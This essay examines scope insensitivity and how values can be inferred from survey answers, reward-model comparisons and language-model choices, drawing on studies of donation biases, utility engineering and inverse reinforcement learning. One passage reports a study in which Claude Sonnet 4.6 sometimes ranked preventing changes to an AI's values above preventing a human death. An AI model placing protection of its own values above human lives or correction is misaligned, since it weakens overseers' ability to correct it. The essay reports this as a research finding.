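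Text that criticises a bias can make a model show more of it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They showed GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstract of one of three scientific reviews and then offered the models a series of gambles. The reviews all treated loss aversion as a bias but differed in how strong they found it. The models showed more loss aversion when the abstract reported a strong effect. By the same mechanism, an essay that complains about people paying $80 for any number of birds could teach a model to answer $80.

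The experiment may make copying seem more inevitable than it is, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. In another experiment, the models read that people preferred one of two equally valuable currencies. The models adopted this preference, but less strongly as it became more expensive. They may therefore imitate a described bias less when the prompt makes its cost obvious, which an isolated question about 200,000 birds does not do.

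### Donations to one victim and to millions

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested these effects on a larger scale, with ten experiments that collected 51,955 usable replies from 16 models by nine developers. In every prompt, Raiyan told the model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars to children in need. The experiments mainly studied the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group described by statistics. In all but the first experiment, Raiyan instructed the models to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". The results therefore mostly show how models imitate donors, and are weaker evidence of what the same models would recommend as advisers.

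The first experiment compared models' gifts to a named child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali, with their gifts to millions of people facing hunger. The average gift was $4.06 for the child and $3.79 for the millions. An appendix gives lower averages for both halves of the same replies, so the exact amounts are doubtful, but the child received more in each half. The gap was 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the average that Raiyan cites from human studies of single victims. The gap varied greatly between models. Kimi K2.5 gave the child $1.18 more, while GPT-5.2 gave the child 68 cents less.

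Raiyan also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text and so are closer to pure imitators, with versions trained further to follow instructions and be helpful. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations in the base version of LLaMA 3 70B and 1.38 in the instruction-tuned version, which Raiyan takes as evidence that the further training amplifies the bias. But the gaps in dollars were similar, at $0.86 and $0.99. Most of the apparent increase comes from the tuned model's replies varying less, since it gave the named child $5 every time. The smaller LLaMA 3 8B doesn't provide a useful comparison, because its base version often failed to produce a usable answer and its tuned version gave $5 to everyone.

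The experiment on numbers varied the number of hungry children from one to 3 million. The mean gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million. The number of children explained only 6 percent of the variation in gifts overall, but a third for LLaMA 3 70B and none for Qwen3 235B or IBM's Granite. Comparing a large number to something familiar, such as a full football stadium, raised gifts somewhat but did not stop the decline.

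These prompts vary how many children need help, but a $5 gift buys the same amount of food in a small famine as in a large one. A donor who cared only about outcomes could reasonably give the same sum in both, although Raiyan argues that a rational agent would give more as the number of victims rises. The prompt about one child also named her, so part of the decline may come from no longer naming a victim.

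A comparison between one sick child and eight is closer to the bird survey. When the prompt described every child in full, the average gifts were $3.598 for one and $3.594 for eight. Without the descriptions, they were $3.33 and $3.13. Again, the prompts did not state how many children a gift would save. The models also could not give more than $5, which was too little to show proportional valuation. If helping one child is worth $3.60, helping eight would be worth $28.80.

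The task also mixes the value of the act with the value of the outcome. A model would give the same amount to one child as to eight whether it imitated donors with a fixed warm glow or donors whose V(n) was flat. Raiyan tried to trace the models' motives through their ratings of distress and sympathy. Distress accounted statistically for 27 percent of the effect of describing the victims, and empathy for 6 percent. But each model had to state its gift before its ratings, so it may have chosen the ratings to match the gift.

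Asking the models to reason first had different effects depending on what they had to reason about:

| Reasoning requested | Mean gift to identified child | Mean gift to statistical victims | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| General, step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| About the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| About lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

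The gap grew under the general prompt, even though that prompt mentioned how many people could be helped and the most effective use of the money. Only the last, utilitarian prompt removed the gap, mainly by raising gifts to the statistical victims. This supports the idea that a prompt can elicit a different pattern from the same model. Raiyan didn't test the utilitarian prompt with different numbers of victims, so it's unclear whether it would make gifts sensitive to scale.

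Milder interventions did little to raise gifts to the statistical victims. Almost all the models could define the identifiable victim effect, but reading about it left their gifts to the named child unchanged and reduced their gifts to the statistical victims by about 18 cents. Most of the preference for the named child remained even when a prompt called it irrational and asked for consistency. Models gave the named child less after arithmetic exercises than after questions about feelings ($2.84 against $3.35), but their gifts to the statistical victims changed little. When models had to divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for millions, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28 on average, and kept the rest.

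The remaining experiments varied who the child was. Adding an age to a bare description raised the average gift by 38 cents. Adding the child's sex, name and home town lowered it again, and only a full life story restored it. Named children in the United States received $4.08, compared with $3.80 for those in Mali. The number of children stayed fixed in all these comparisons, yet several of them changed the average gift far more than going from one fully described child to eight.

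### Plausible averages and wrong effects

A simulated survey can match people's average answers and still be wrong about how those answers change. In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) gave three small, older models the personal details of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment. The experiment tested 11 ways to influence attitudes to climate change, such as describing the scientific consensus or asking people to imagine their future selves. The models had to predict each person's climate beliefs, support for climate policy and environmental action.

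On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' average errors in national levels of belief were less than one point, but they misjudged the effects of the interventions by about 9 points on average across the three outcomes. Simple linear regression was off by about 4 points, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the study's own data. The models also exaggerated how closely action follows belief. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in the simulation by GPT-4o mini.

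Better prompts did not reliably fix the problem. Adding examples of similar respondents brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones, but it raised Claude 3 Haiku's average error for effects on action from 8 points to 44. Asking the models to first reason through a person's values and beliefs reduced the errors for belief and policy support but hardly helped with action. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, using political surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several ways. They argue that producing overall results similar to those of human respondents is not enough to justify replacing them with models.

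Scope sensitivity is an effect of this kind, because it is the change in an answer when n changes. The three Atlanta groups averaged $82. A simulator that answered $82 to every questionnaire would match that average but show no sensitivity to scale. One that answered $40, $80 and $126 would also match it, while more than tripling its answer from the smallest programme to the largest. Finding out what a model has learned about scale therefore requires varying n and comparing the answers.

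In September 2026, Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, used a published survey about water quality in the Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a policy that would improve the water and raise the household's annual taxes. They varied the tax from $20 to $3,000 to estimate the most that each model would advise the household to pay. The policies covered the household's own watershed, another watershed of the same size, or a region about 25 times larger that included the home.

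For two of the older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, most of the policies gave no usable estimate, because the models recommended a yes vote at almost any price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scope test that Alexander and Kling could score. But a model passes if it values the larger area at least as highly as the smaller one, so an identical answer for both is good enough. These are the estimates for improving water quality by one level, for a household with an income of $75,000:

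| | Own watershed | One other watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | $316 | $165 | $300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |

People in the original survey offered about the same for the region as for their own watershed. Sonnet 5 and Terra each offered about 27 percent more for the region. Most of the region is far from the home, and people reasonably care more about nearby water, so neither figure should be 25 times larger. Even so, Sonnet 5 valued a single distant watershed at $462, but adding the rest of the region to the home watershed raised its estimate by only $308. For Terra, the corresponding amounts were $925 and $443. The estimates are noisy, and Alexander and Kling collected the regional ones a week after the others, possibly from updated versions of the models. Two other policies set a minimum standard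 for water quality. Under the laxer standard, Terra's estimate rose by almost half from the local watershed to the region, while Sonnet 5's fell by 13 percent, possibly by chance. Under the stricter standard, Sonnet 5's estimate hardly changed, and Terra's estimates for both areas were above the highest tax tested.

Like the human respondents, both models add little for a larger area, although the models' sums are several times higher. They may have learned this pattern from people's answers. Alexander and Kling suggest that a model could instead pass their tests with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance. Such a rule would give sums that barely change with size for large areas, even if the model had never learned from a respondent who ignored scale.

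## What side-by-side comparisons teach about scale

Shoppers in Atlanta could not compare 2,000 birds with 200,000, because each questionnaire gave only one number. Psychologists call judging one option on its own "separate evaluation" and judging several side by side "joint evaluation." Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) suggest in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that people make all their judgments and decisions in one of these two modes or some combination.

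Which option people prefer can depend on whether they see the options separately or side by side. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about Sunstein's (2018) paper of the same name, gives the example of two dictionaries. One has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other has 10,000 entries and looks new. People who see only one dictionary value the new-looking one more highly, but people who see both prefer the one with more entries.

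*The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) explains such reversals by how easy each feature is to judge alone. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they have a second dictionary to compare it with. Hsee (1998) found a similar reversal with dinnerware. People who saw only one set judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than the same 24 pieces with seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but people who saw both sets together preferred the larger one.

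The number of birds in the Atlanta survey, like the number of dictionary entries, is hard to judge without a comparison, while the harm to a bird dying in oil is as easy to judge as a torn cover. People could therefore care about the number and still give answers that don't reflect it. *General Evaluability Theory* applies the same idea to the neglect of duration, which Kahneman and colleagues had explained by people's focus on a typical moment.

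Joint evaluation also has problems. When two programmes differ only in the number of birds, respondents can tell that the researcher is interested in that number. Some may offer more for the larger programme only because offering the same sum would look foolish. Sunstein finds that the experiments don't settle whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable.

### People who value several amounts

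A study can also measure one person's sensitivity to scale by asking them about several quantities, as Chung did with two rainforest programmes. A US experiment with 600 participants used human lives and tested a much wider range. The questions were about costs to the whole country instead of personal payments, so respondents' own budgets and the pleasure of giving should have mattered less. Some participants gave the national cost they would accept for each of three regulations, which would prolong 10, 100 and 1,000 lives. Others gave the number of lives that would justify costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Whether the amounts appeared in rising or falling order made little difference.

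Participants responded to scale, but when the given quantity changed tenfold, their answers generally changed less than tenfold. Suppose that the answers rise fivefold each time. The two versions of the question then lead to opposite conclusions:

| Given | Answer | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lives | $100 million | $10 million |
| 100 lives | $500 million | $5 million |
| 1,000 lives | $2.5 billion | $2.5 million |
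| $100 million | 10 lives | $10 million |
| $1 billion | 50 lives | $20 million |
| $10 billion | 250 lives | $40 million |

The real answers followed this pattern, with the implied value per life falling as programmes grew when the question started from lives and rising when it started from costs. These results cannot both describe the same V(n). A simpler explanation is that people adjust their answers too little, whether they answer in dollars or in lives. A learner given only the version that starts from lives would wrongly infer a declining value per life. Averaged over both versions, the value per life rose with programme size, which is the opposite of what a flat V(n) predicts. Some subgroups also gave answers that rose proportionally or faster.

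### What a reward model learns from choices

Reward models learn from joint evaluation, because each training example is a choice between two options. The rule introduced earlier, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability, is usually written

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the model receives a penalty of

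−ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose that people choose between programmes that differ only in the number of birds saved, and always choose the larger number. The penalty then keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows:

| Gap between scores | Predicted chance that the larger programme wins | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

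A larger gap between the scores always fits the comparisons better, so there is no best-fitting gap. The model's final scores depend on when training stops, what the developer does to discourage extreme scores, and how the model generalises from other examples.

The choices fix the order of the three programmes but not the spacing between their scores. A reward model trained on them will score 200,000 birds above 20,000 and 20,000 above 2,000, an order the Atlanta answers could hardly establish. However, scores of 10, 20 and 30, which rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in birds, predict the choices almost perfectly, and so do scores of 10, 100 and 1,000, which are proportional to the number of birds.

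A machine that only has to pick the best of several certain outcomes needs just their order. The planner in the previous section, who had to weigh two small projects against a large one, needed more than that, and so does a machine that must decide whether to risk a certain success for a chance of a bigger one.

When people disagree or make mistakes, the data favour a particular gap between two options' scores. An option that wins 90 percent of the time should score about 2.2 points above its rival. But this gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Nearly everyone who reads carefully would rather save 2,001 birds than 2,000, so the model may assign a large gap to a difference of one bird. A choice between saving 200,000 birds and restoring a river might split people 60 to 40, which gives a gap of only 0.4, even if everyone has strong feelings about it.

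Comparisons do have an advantage if people's answers include a fixed warm glow. If choosing either programme would give a person the same glow, the glow cancels out, as in Bishop's subtraction. But it doesn't cancel out when one option is to do nothing, because only the other option involves helping.

### Fixing the proportions with another good

To learn how large the gaps are, a researcher can make people trade birds against something else they value. Suppose people are indifferent between saving 2,000 birds at no cost and saving 20,000 birds for $30 a year. The additional 18,000 birds are then worth $30 a year to them. The researcher next asks how much more they would pay each year to go from 20,000 birds to 200,000. An answer of $30 means that each tenfold increase has the same value, whereas $300 means that value grows in proportion to the number of birds. This assumes that a dollar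 matters about equally throughout the range, which becomes doubtful if the sums are a large part of someone's income.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used trade-offs of this kind to compare people's choices with a language model's. The researchers showed Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described people's families, careers and hobbies, and the researchers randomly varied details such as household income, age at death and whether the story mentioned hardship at work. The analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then chose from the same pairs of stories, before the human results were public.

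The researchers estimated how much each detail affected the choices, then divided the effect of a longer life by the effect of a higher income. This ratio expresses the value of a longer life in terms of income. Unlike the scores of a reward model, it doesn't depend on how many respondents choose at random. If a fifth of them did, both effects would shrink by a fifth, but their ratio would stay the same.

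GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The correlation between two people who saw the same pair of stories was 0.22. The correlation between a person and the model was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. This is partly because people are inconsistent. Those who saw a pair again four weeks later chose the same story only 74 percent of the time, while the model's choices were much more consistent.

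Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which option people chose but worse at estimating how much each feature mattered to them. Without reasoning, it valued a longer life, relative to income, about 45 percent more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 31 percent less, though neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, it valued a longer life about 127 percent more than people did and avoiding hardship about 75 percent more.

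The study is less informative about scope. Ages at death ranged only from 60 to 90, and the analysis assumed that a given percentage increase in lifespan always has the same effect. People also chose lives for themselves, so none of the choices involved helping others or saving different numbers of people.

### Fixing the proportions with gambles

Gambles can measure the gaps without using another good. The standard method assumes that people maximize expected utility, meaning that they weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose someone is indifferent between saving 20,000 birds for certain and a coin flip that saves either 2,000 or 200,000. It follows that

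V(20,000) = ½ V(2,000) + ½ V(200,000).

For this person, 20,000 birds lie exactly halfway in value between the other two numbers. If value were proportional to the number of birds, the halfway point would be 101,000. Enough questions of this kind determine the shape of V(n), leaving only its unit and zero point to choose.

The drawback is that a person's response to a gamble also depends on their attitude to risk. Someone who values every bird equally may still prefer a guaranteed rescue because they would hate to lose the coin flip. Because the method assumes expected utility, it accounts for this caution by giving additional birds less value in V(n).

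### Language models rating amounts alone and together

Language models also respond more to quantity in joint evaluation. In the study of feelings about money mentioned earlier, Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts between 20 pence and £12. They fitted the ratings with power curves like the one for the Atlanta answers, where an exponent near 0 means the amount hardly matters and an exponent of 1 means the rating is proportional to the amount.

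The largest sum was 60 times the smallest. The last column below gives the strength of the feeling about £12, as a multiple of the feeling about 20 pence, that each exponent implies:

| How the models rated the sums | Models | Exponent | £12 relative to 20 pence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | 9 | 0.01 to 0.37 | 1.04 to 4.5 times |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 2 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
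| All in one prompt | 2 | 0.87 to 0.98 | 35 to 55 times |

The lowest exponents are close to the 0.02 that describes the Atlanta answers. One reason is that a model rating a single sum isn't shown the other sums that must fit on the same scale. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £2 or less an average rating of about 38 out of 50, which left little room for larger gains. Separate ratings from a base version of Llama 3.1 405B were also nearly flat, with an exponent of about 0.07. This suggests that models learn the pattern from text and not from later training to be helpful, although the base model was tested earlier, with slightly different prompts.

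Only GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 were tested in all three conditions. When they rated every sum in one prompt, they also had to answer with a numbered list, which may have led them to spread out their ratings. But the exponents also rose, from 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56, when the models rated sums one at a time with their earlier ratings in view, so comparison is the more likely cause. The same pattern appeared when the models rated percentage changes in share prices, with exponents of 0.98–0.99 in joint evaluation.

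These exponents are a poor guide to the models' choices. If a model with an exponent of 0.2 chose according to its isolated ratings, it would value a coin flip between £10 and nothing at 31 pence. But GPT-5 nano, Kimi K2.5 and three other models accepted at least 94 percent of the gambles that had a higher average payoff than the alternative. Every choice involves a comparison, so choosing may bring out the more proportional valuation.

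The experiment had the model imagine winning or losing small sums of money, so it doesn't show that ratings of lives saved would also become proportional. For sums up to £12, proportional ratings follow naturally from simple arithmetic, but comparisons involving people may bring in other considerations. When Raiyan's models divided money between one named child and a fund for millions, they still gave more to the child.

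### Logarithmic values for lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied preference inference to language models. They repeatedly gave a model descriptions of two states of the world and asked which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders because undecided models often choose the same letter in both.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread s:

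P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)).

The function Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability, much as σ does in a reward model. Among 23 language models, the larger ones chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triplets of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

To compare the lives of different groups, the researchers asked about different numbers of people being saved and fitted a logarithmic curve for each group:

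U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for the group. The researchers calculated exchange rates from these curves and found, in one widely reported result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in lives adds the same value, so going from 1 life to 1,000 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 1,000,000. An agent that maximized the expected value of this curve would therefore be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and a coin flip between saving 1 and saving 1,000,000:

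½ (a ln 1 + b) + ½ (a ln 1,000,000 + b) = a ln 1,000 + b.

The coin flip saves about 500,000 people on average, so an agent that chose the certain option would give up about 499,000 expected lives. Other curves give very different results for the same coin flip:

| Value of N lives | Certain number of lives equal in value to the coin flip |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1,000 |
| N^0.02, the exponent from the bird survey | about 1,600 |
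| N^0.37, the highest exponent for money rated alone | about 156,000 |
| N^0.87, the lowest exponent for money rated together | about 451,000 |
| Proportional to N | about 500,000 |

The logarithm also fails when a gamble might save nobody, because ln 0 is minus infinity. An agent that followed the curve literally would choose to save one person for certain over a 99.9 percent chance of saving a million.

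Mazeika and colleagues chose the form of the curve, so the coin-flip result partly reflects that choice. They had some basis for it, since they first estimated the value of each outcome without assuming any curve and found that a logarithm often fitted those estimates very well. But they left out groups for which it fitted poorly, and a power curve with a small exponent would look almost the same over a limited range.

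The Thurstonian method can itself produce a logarithmic curve, because it infers the gap between two outcomes from how reliably the model chooses one over the other. Suppose a model prefers 200 lives to 100 exactly as reliably as it prefers 2,000 to 1,000, because both pairs have the same ratio. If the spreads are also the same, the method must assign both pairs the same gap. Equal gaps for equal ratios make the curve logarithmic, even if the model would treat every life equally when facing a gamble.

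One of the study's tests partly answers this objection. The researchers had models compare lotteries with guaranteed outcomes, and checked whether the value of a lottery matched the average value of its possible results. The match was closer in more capable models, which is some evidence that the gaps reflect more than how consistently the models choose. But the test used a general set of outcomes and didn't directly check the curves for numbers of lives. Offering models the coin flip itself would be more informative.

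Critics also doubt that the models understood the question as intended. A model asked which state of the world it prefers may treat the options as two pieces of news, without assuming that choosing one group means letting the other die. When one critic reran the experiment with prompts that said who would die under each option, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The critic also found that the estimated values were sometimes in the wrong order for obvious pairs, such as $600,000 above $800,000, probably because of noise. The researchers replied that they had meant the models to judge the state of the world each piece of news implied, and that their prompts presented the groups clearly enough as alternatives.

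Mazeika and colleagues also tested other changes to the prompts, including translations into six other languages and different labels for the options, and GPT-4o's values remained highly correlated across these changes. However, values can be highly correlated across many outcomes even when the exchange rate between two of them changes a lot.

### Whether the inferred values carry over

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's exchange rates depend on the task it is doing. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes, either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes included gaining or owing money, saving animals, preventing one death in various regions, and world events such as nuclear war.

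The broad order of outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none when it had no other task.

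This is a problem for any attempt to recover proportions, because pricing birds in dollars depends on a stable exchange rate. The study doesn't measure the shape of V(n), since its outcomes for human life always involved one death or one additional year of life. Some of the larger shifts may also be exaggerated. The researchers divided one outcome's value by another's, with "no change" set to zero, so a small shift in an outcome close to zero can change the ratio a lot.

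In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked whether models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. They estimated seven models' preferences with the earlier study's method, and the estimates correctly predicted 94 percent of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people or animals.

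Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared work done for a highly ranked outcome with work done for a low-ranked one. The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Larger gaps in estimated value made no difference, and even prompts that offered the chance to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. The models were capable of better work, since telling them directly to make a strong effort raised quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Work written with this instruction won about 77 percent of the comparisons.

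The models may not have believed that an essay would save anyone, just as survey respondents may doubt that anyone will collect their money. Still, the result is evidence against treating the estimated values as goals that a model pursues whenever it can. Reward models trained on human comparisons are different because developers train language models to earn high scores from them. If a reward model ranks responses correctly but gets the size of the gaps between their scores wrong, the language model learns to act on those gaps.

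## Inferring outcome values when the answers may contain error

A machine could infer V(n) from the bird survey using a different observation model for each interpretation of the answers. All of these models fit the mean answers of $80, $78 and $88, but depending on the model, 200,000 birds are worth either a tenth more than 2,000 or a hundred times as much.

### Four fits to the same three means

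If every answer is the respondent's outcome value plus a random error, V(n) is the flat curve that an imitator would learn, about $67 × n^0.02.

On the warm-glow reading, each answer contains a fixed sum for the act of helping. If each bird also has a constant value, the line that best fits the means is

answer = $78.56 + $0.0000465 × n.

Only the second part is V(n), which comes to 9 cents for 2,000 birds and $9.31 for 200,000.

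On the attitude reading, the number of birds plays no part in the answers, and the best fit is a constant $82. A learner that uses this model starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible V(n) before it sees any data, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(V given the answers) ∝ P(the answers given V) × P(V).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Under the attitude model, the answers are equally probable whatever V(n) is, so the posterior equals the prior. A learner that initially gave a proportional V(n) a probability of 70 percent still gives it 70 percent after 855 answers.

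On the artifact reading, people value the number of birds they believe the programme will save, m. Suppose they value each bird at c dollars, so that their answer is c × m. If c is 4 cents, the three groups believed on average that the nets would save 2,000, 1,950 and 2,200 birds. If c is a tenth of a cent, the averages are 80,000, 78,000 and 88,000. Both values of c match the mean answers exactly and make V(n) proportional to n, so finding c requires separate evidence about what people believed.

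| Observation model | Fitted answers for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds | Predicted answer for 20 million | V(200,000) ÷ V(2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is the outcome value | $78, $82, $86 | $94 | 1.1 |
| Warm glow plus a constant value per bird | $79, $79, $88 | $1,010 | 100 |
| Attitude | $82, $82, $82 | $82 | Set by the prior |
| Artifact, with a constant value per bird | $80, $78, $88 | Depends on what people believe | 100 |

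The $94 comes from a curve fitted to all three means. A curve through only the first and last means predicts $97. The warm-glow model's prediction for 20 million birds is more than ten times either figure, although the two models never differ by more than about $2.50 within the range of the survey.

The three means are not enough to distinguish between the first three models in the table. Given the spread of the answers and the size of the groups, the means have standard errors of about $11, $8 and $10, and each of these models predicts every mean to within one standard error. A learner that gave the three models equal probability at the start and compared their best fits would end up with about 33 percent on the outcome-value model, 38 percent on warm glow and 28 percent on attitude.

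Asking another group about 20 million birds would help less than the table suggests. The value per bird in the warm-glow model could be anywhere from zero to 0.017 cents, so the model's prediction ranges from about $80 to $3,500. An average answer of $1,000 would be strong evidence against the flat curve, but an average of $90 would be compatible with either model. The region also has only 8.5 million waterfowl, so the question would have to describe a different programme. The predictions for saving all 8.5 million are still far apart, at $93 and $474, but such a programme would decide whether the region has any waterfowl, which makes it a different good from saving some of them.

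### Why behaviour does not divide into values and errors

A learner might try to work out the observation model from behaviour as well, along with the values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The person's policy π is what they would do in every possible situation, so

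p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows the policy π perfectly, so more observations can't help it. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. In the bird survey, the planner "write about $80 whatever you value" reproduces the answers whether V(n) is flat, V(n) is proportional to n, or people want the birds to die.

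Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They build three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour. In the first, the person values nothing and follows the policy π by rote. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both the rationality and the reward, so the person hates everything they do and always picks the action they like least.

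These explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Running any correct planner on its reward function produces π, so the two together can't be much simpler than π, and each absurd explanation adds only a few lines of code to π. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of someone's biases needs more information, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

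"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that simplicity can't separate a reward function from its opposite. If a reward function R and a planner p explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. The second pair needs a program hardly longer than the first. A learner that relied only on simplicity would therefore have no reason to think that the Atlanta shoppers wanted the birds to live.

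Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues. It implies that whatever a machine does without knowing the reward function, its loss under some possible reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

Two of the bird models resemble the absurd explanations, which nobody would seriously propose. The model that takes each answer as an outcome value treats everything people write as a value, just as the assumption of perfect rationality implies that people want to do exactly what they do. The attitude model, with V(n) set to zero, treats everything as habit. An analyst who rejects these extremes already has a view about what people are likely to value and which departures from those values count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such views "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and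 irrationality, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

Researchers can supply an assumption by studying behaviour where the values are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work in which researchers estimated a person's driving skill using the fact that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. For scope insensitivity, a researcher could ask people to price bags of 20, 200 or 2,000 tokens, where each token can be exchanged for a cent. If people underpriced the large bags, the researcher could use the size of their error to correct the answers about birds. The correction would assume that people make the same error about birds as about tokens.

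People neglect quantity even in questions where doing so is plainly a mistake. Early in 2012, Mellers and colleagues asked forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall. One group gave an average of 40 percent for the next three months, and another gave 41 percent for the next six. The longer period should have raised the estimate, as it did among an elite group of forecasters, who gave 15 percent for three months and 24 percent for six. The ordinary forecasters' answers were flatter than most in this research. They show that flat answers can result from how people handle numbers rather than from what they value, but they don't show that this happened in Atlanta.

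### What a wrong observation model does

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two problems. Even with the right observation model, several reward functions may explain the same behaviour. If the observation model is wrong, the learner may also settle on a reward function that is simply false. In their notation, a person with true reward function R* behaves according to g(R*). The learner assumes a different model, f, and looks for a reward function R_h that satisfies

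f(R_h) = g(R*).

Suppose the warm-glow model is true of the bird survey, but the learner treats each answer as an outcome value. It then overvalues every programme by $78.56. Offered a choice between saving 2,000 birds for certain and an 85 percent chance of saving 200,000, it values the first option at $78.65 and the second at 85 percent of $87.87, or $74.69, so it chooses the first. The true values of the two options are 9 cents and $7.91. The learner's choice saves 168,000 fewer birds on average, even though its model predicts the survey answers perfectly.

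How much error a learner can tolerate depends on its model of how people choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes people always act optimally can tolerate none. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, as the reward models described earlier do, will still find the best course of action as long as people take the best option more often than any other. But if it also needs to rank all the alternatives correctly, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong estimate of how noisy people are, and a warm glow that people add to every answer is a different kind of error.

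In that paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that a learner with a nearly correct description of the person's situation would probably get nearly correct results. Their later *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank every course of action the same way. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or what their actions lead to, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which they regard as a very large error.

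If the artifact reading is right, an analyst who treats the questionnaire's numbers as accurate is wrong about what respondents think their actions lead to. But these theorems concern the worst case, which a learner may avoid if it can rule out many reward functions in advance. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduced those errors.

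*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly explains that choices alone do not reveal both what people want and what they believe. If an analyst already knows what someone wants, as with a player who serves to win, that person's choices can reveal their beliefs. This supports the earlier suggestion to ask respondents what they expected the nets to achieve.

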